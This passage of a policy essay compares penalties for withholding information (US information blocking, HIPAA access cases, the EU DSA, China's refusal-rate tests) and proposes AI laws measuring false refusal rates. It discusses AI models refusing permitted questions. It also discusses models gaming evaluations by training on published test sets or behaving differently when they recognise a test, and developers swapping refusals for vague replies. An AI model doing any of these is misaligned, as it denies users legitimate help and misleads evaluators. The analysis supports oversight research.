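HHS had received more than 1,600 complaints of information blocking by mid-February 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon*. That month Thomas Keane, the head of ASTP/ONC, said the government had taken no enforcement action since Congress banned the practice. Five months earlier, HHS-OIG (2025), the department's inspector general, had said that "enforcement is active".

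Reynolds (2026) reported in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* that the count of possible violations had reached 2,450 by October 2026. Complaints averaged about 25 a month until August 2025 and about 80 a month afterwards. HHS announced a "crackdown" in September 2025 and urged patients to report offenders, so publicity may explain the rise better than any increase in blocking.

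HHS does not appear to have fined anyone yet. At the end of August 2026, the health-care lawyer Fisher was still wondering when enforcement would come (*Record Access Remains an Issue*, 2026). Part of the delay arose because fines for developers became possible only in September 2023 and the Medicare consequences only in mid-2024 (Alston & Bird, 2026). The inspector general had also made clear that it lacked the resources to investigate the large volume of claims (Arnold & Porter, 2025).

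In February 2026 ASTP/ONC announced it had begun sending developers letters about possible violations. A developer can dispute the letter, and if the dispute fails, it gets a corrective plan. Healthcare Dive reported that the office would withdraw the software's certification only if the developer neglected the plan.

Information blocking may have declined without any fines. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reported that more than 90% of exchanges had encountered at least one possible case in 2019, compared with 71% in 2025. The threat of penalties may have persuaded some companies to share, but better software could have had the same effect. The figures don't show how often each exchange encountered possible blocking, and ASTP/ONC said that some companies could still be blocking information frequently.

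Keane told a conference that what was "great about the law is it doesn't say exactly what an instance constitutes", because the fines could in theory be very large. The inspector general has been more specific. In one example that Compliance Today describes, a company commits a single violation by changing its system to reject every request from a certain platform. A company that considers requests separately and refuses them all commits a violation with each refusal.

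The inspector general considers how many patients were affected when setting a fine, but the fine is capped at $1 million per violation. If 1,000 patients lose access, the maximum fine is $1 million for a single automatic block but $1 billion for separate refusals, because each refusal counts as a violation. An AI law that counted violations this way would make a blanket filter cheaper than case-by-case judgement.

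ASTP/ONC had also proposed to narrow the grounds for refusing requests, according to the law firm McDermott. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the agency finalised other parts of the same package in October 2026 but postponed its decisions on information blocking. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, had objected to the proposed changes and welcomed the delay.

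### A simpler duty, with more penalties

HHS has penalised far more providers for breaking an older and narrower duty. Under HIPAA, providers must give patients their own records within 30 days of a request, or 60 if they extend the deadline. HHS fined Cignet for breaking this rule in 2011 and made such cases a priority in 2019.

HHS announced its 55th case under that initiative in August 2026. In January 2023, a patient had asked Azul Vision, a California eye-care company, for her records. She complained that April and received the records in January 2025, after HHS had begun investigating. The company paid $50,000 and accepted two years of monitoring.

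A missed deadline is much easier to prove than information blocking. The patient knows when she asked and when the records arrived, and HHS doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company believed about its policies. That probably explains much of the difference between 55 right-of-access cases and no information-blocking cases, though the right of access also had a head start of more than a decade.

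Even these cases have become rare. HHS reached its 52nd in January 2025, according to MLO's *OCR settles medical records accessibility investigation* (2025). It had averaged about ten a year until then but added only three in the next 19 months.

The settlements are usually modest. A New York doctor paid $15,000 in 2020, according to *OCR Settles Eleventh Investigation in HIPAA Right of Access Initiative* (Dissent, 2020). Barnes & Thornburg's *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action* describes a patient who had to ask the occupational health company Concentra for their records six times.

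Poor security tends to cost institutions more than withholding records does. In October 2024 HHS fined a dental practice $70,000 for withholding records, while the security cases it listed between July and October that year cost from $90,000 to $950,000. The difference may be fair, since a ransomware attack can expose thousands of patients' records and an access case usually concerns one patient. But a compliance officer with a fixed budget would have reason to worry more about leaks than about refusing access to records.

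Nobody seems to have measured whether the 55 cases changed hospitals' behaviour. Researchers could find out by repeating the 2017 telephone survey of hospitals' records departments.

### A British duty to share and a European right to appeal

In England and Wales, the Children Act 1989 requires some public bodies, including councils and NHS trusts, to help a local authority investigate whether a child is at risk. They must give it relevant information if it asks, unless helping would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. The Act sets no fine for refusing.

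The football club in the earlier example is not one of these bodies, so it may report its suspicions about a player's parents but doesn't have to. A hospital that receives a request is in an easier position, because the council has already decided that the case deserves an investigation and the hospital's staff don't have to make that judgement alone. A bill that the British government introduced in December 2024 proposed a wider duty for professionals to share such information without waiting for a request.

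The EU's Digital Services Act relies on appeals rather than a fine for each lawful post removed. A social network that removes a post must give the user its reasons and a free way to complain, and software alone may not decide the complaint. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the network. If the user wins there, the network pays the body's fees, so careless removals can cost it a little money.

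Networks must also publish how many complaints they received and how often they reversed their decisions. These reversal rates are easy to misread. Suppose a network removes 10,000 posts, and users appeal 100 of the removals and win 40. The reversal rate is 40%, but the appeals show only that at least 0.4% of all the removals were wrong. If most people with a good case didn't appeal, the true share could be many times higher.

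The Act sets a more useful precedent for AI by requiring networks that moderate posts automatically to publish indicators of the software's accuracy and possible rate of error. An AI model's false refusal rate is the same kind of figure.

### China's limits on refusing too little and too much

China has companies test generative AI models for both too little and too much refusal. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document for companies assessing the safety of generative AI services they offer to the public. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It then tests the model on a random sample of at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the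 document in November 2025.

The forbidden material includes incitement to subvert the state and content that harms the country's image, so a model must refuse to produce some political speech that other countries protect. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, its history and its national heroes. A chatbot therefore cannot pass by avoiding politics, and the company must separately check that its answers are acceptable. The limit on refusals makes a model talk about politics in terms the government accepts. The effect of any such limit depends on who decides which questions a model should answer.

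A 5% limit is also loose, since it allows one refusal for every 20 permitted questions. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused far less often in the company's own tests, although the two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

The samples are small enough that chance can change the result. With 300 permitted questions, a model passes if it refuses no more than 15. A model whose true refusal rate is 4% would fail about 15% of the time by chance, and one whose true rate is 6% would pass more than a quarter of the time. With 3,000 questions, each mistake would happen about 1% of the time or less.

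A model can also meet an overall limit while refusing to discuss one subject at all. TC260-003 requires at least 20 questions on each permitted subject. If a set of 500 contained 20 questions about health, a model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would have a false refusal rate of 4% and should usually pass.

### What an AI law could require

A law could make developers publish their model's false refusal rate for each subject, next to the rate at which it gives harmful answers. The tests should be run with the filters and system prompt in place, so that the results reflect what users experience. The leading developers already run tests of both kinds, so publishing the results in a common form should not cost much.

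Developers should not choose the test questions, though. If a model refuses 5 out of 100 health questions, adding 900 requests to edit emails, all of which it fulfils, lowers its refusal rate from 5% to 0.5%. An outside evaluator could write the questions with help from people who need the answers, such as school nurses, and keep the questions secret. The evaluator would also have to judge whether the answers were useful, or developers could lower the rate by replacing refusals with vague replies.

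Models may still learn to pass these tests. If a model refuses 1% of the published questions on a subject and 6% of newly written ones of similar difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the published set. New questions won't help if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it. Evaluators could therefore also examine a random sample of requests that the filter blocked in ordinary use. With a sample of 1,000, they could estimate the share that was harmless to within about three percentage points. Strangers would be reading some users' questions, so the evaluator would need strict limits on what it could see and keep.

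Appeals suit some AI decisions better than others. Someone who gets a needless refusal will usually rephrase the question or try another model before filing an appeal. A researcher has much more to gain from an appeal if the company has suspended their account or rejected their application for wider access.

Under *verified access*, a company loosens its limits for professionals once it has checked who they are, as Anthropic does for some biologists. In the earlier calculation, where one request in 10,000 led to misuse, refusing was right only if one misuse did more than about $100,000 of harm. If checks reduced misuse to one request in a million, that threshold would rise to about $10 million, and the model could safely answer many more of these users' questions.

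The calculation assumes that a vetted person who turns bad does no more damage than anyone else. A trained biologist could do far more, so companies may need to refuse the most dangerous requests even from professionals. There is also little public evidence on how well these programmes work. A law could require companies to publish how many people apply, how many they accept and how long they take. It could also borrow the ten-day deadline from the information-blocking rules, so a scientist at a small institution would at least get a written answer.

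### Two penalties at once

Companies can reasonably object to a law that punishes them both for answering and for refusing. The earlier worked example shows when this is a serious problem. As before, an institution pays 100 if its care falls below a standard it expects to be about 10. Now it also pays a counter-penalty if its care exceeds an upper limit it expects to be about 14. Its uncertainty, again measured by *s*, is the same for both limits.

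| Counter-penalty | Care, vague rule (*s* = 2) | Total expected cost, vague rule | Care, clearer rule (*s* = 0.5) | Total expected cost, clearer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 21.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 43.7 | 11.5 | 11.6 |

Under the vague rule, a counter-penalty of 100 reduces the excess care, but the institution expects to pay about 32 in penalties whatever it does. Its total cost nearly triples, and a company that can leave the market may well do so. Under the clearer rule, the counter-penalty costs the institution almost nothing, because it can easily stay between the two limits. Legislators who want to punish excessive caution should therefore clarify the original rule first.

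The information-blocking rules mostly avoid conflict with privacy laws by excusing providers that withhold what those laws forbid them to share. But according to JD Supra's *HHS Finalizes Key Information Blocking Exceptions*, HHS still had to revise the privacy exception because the part that lets a provider honour a patient's request for secrecy conflicted with state laws requiring the exchange of records.

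A limit on refusals could also lead a developer to answer questions it ought to refuse. A company close to a 1% limit might loosen its biology filter, although a single bad answer there could do more harm than thousands of needless refusals. Publishing the rates of both needless refusals and harmful answers would reveal this but not prevent it. For subjects such as biological weapons, where a firm already has too little reason to refuse, a law should require companies to publish both rates but not limit refusals.

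A counter-duty makes more sense for everyday questions in places where people can't switch to another model. New York City's schools already have one towards disabled students, despite the city's ban on AI. A state could add a modest duty towards other pupils. If a teacher asked a district to unblock a subject that the law allows, such as first aid, the district would have ten business days to agree or explain its refusal in writing. An official would have to sign the refusal and could be blamed for it.
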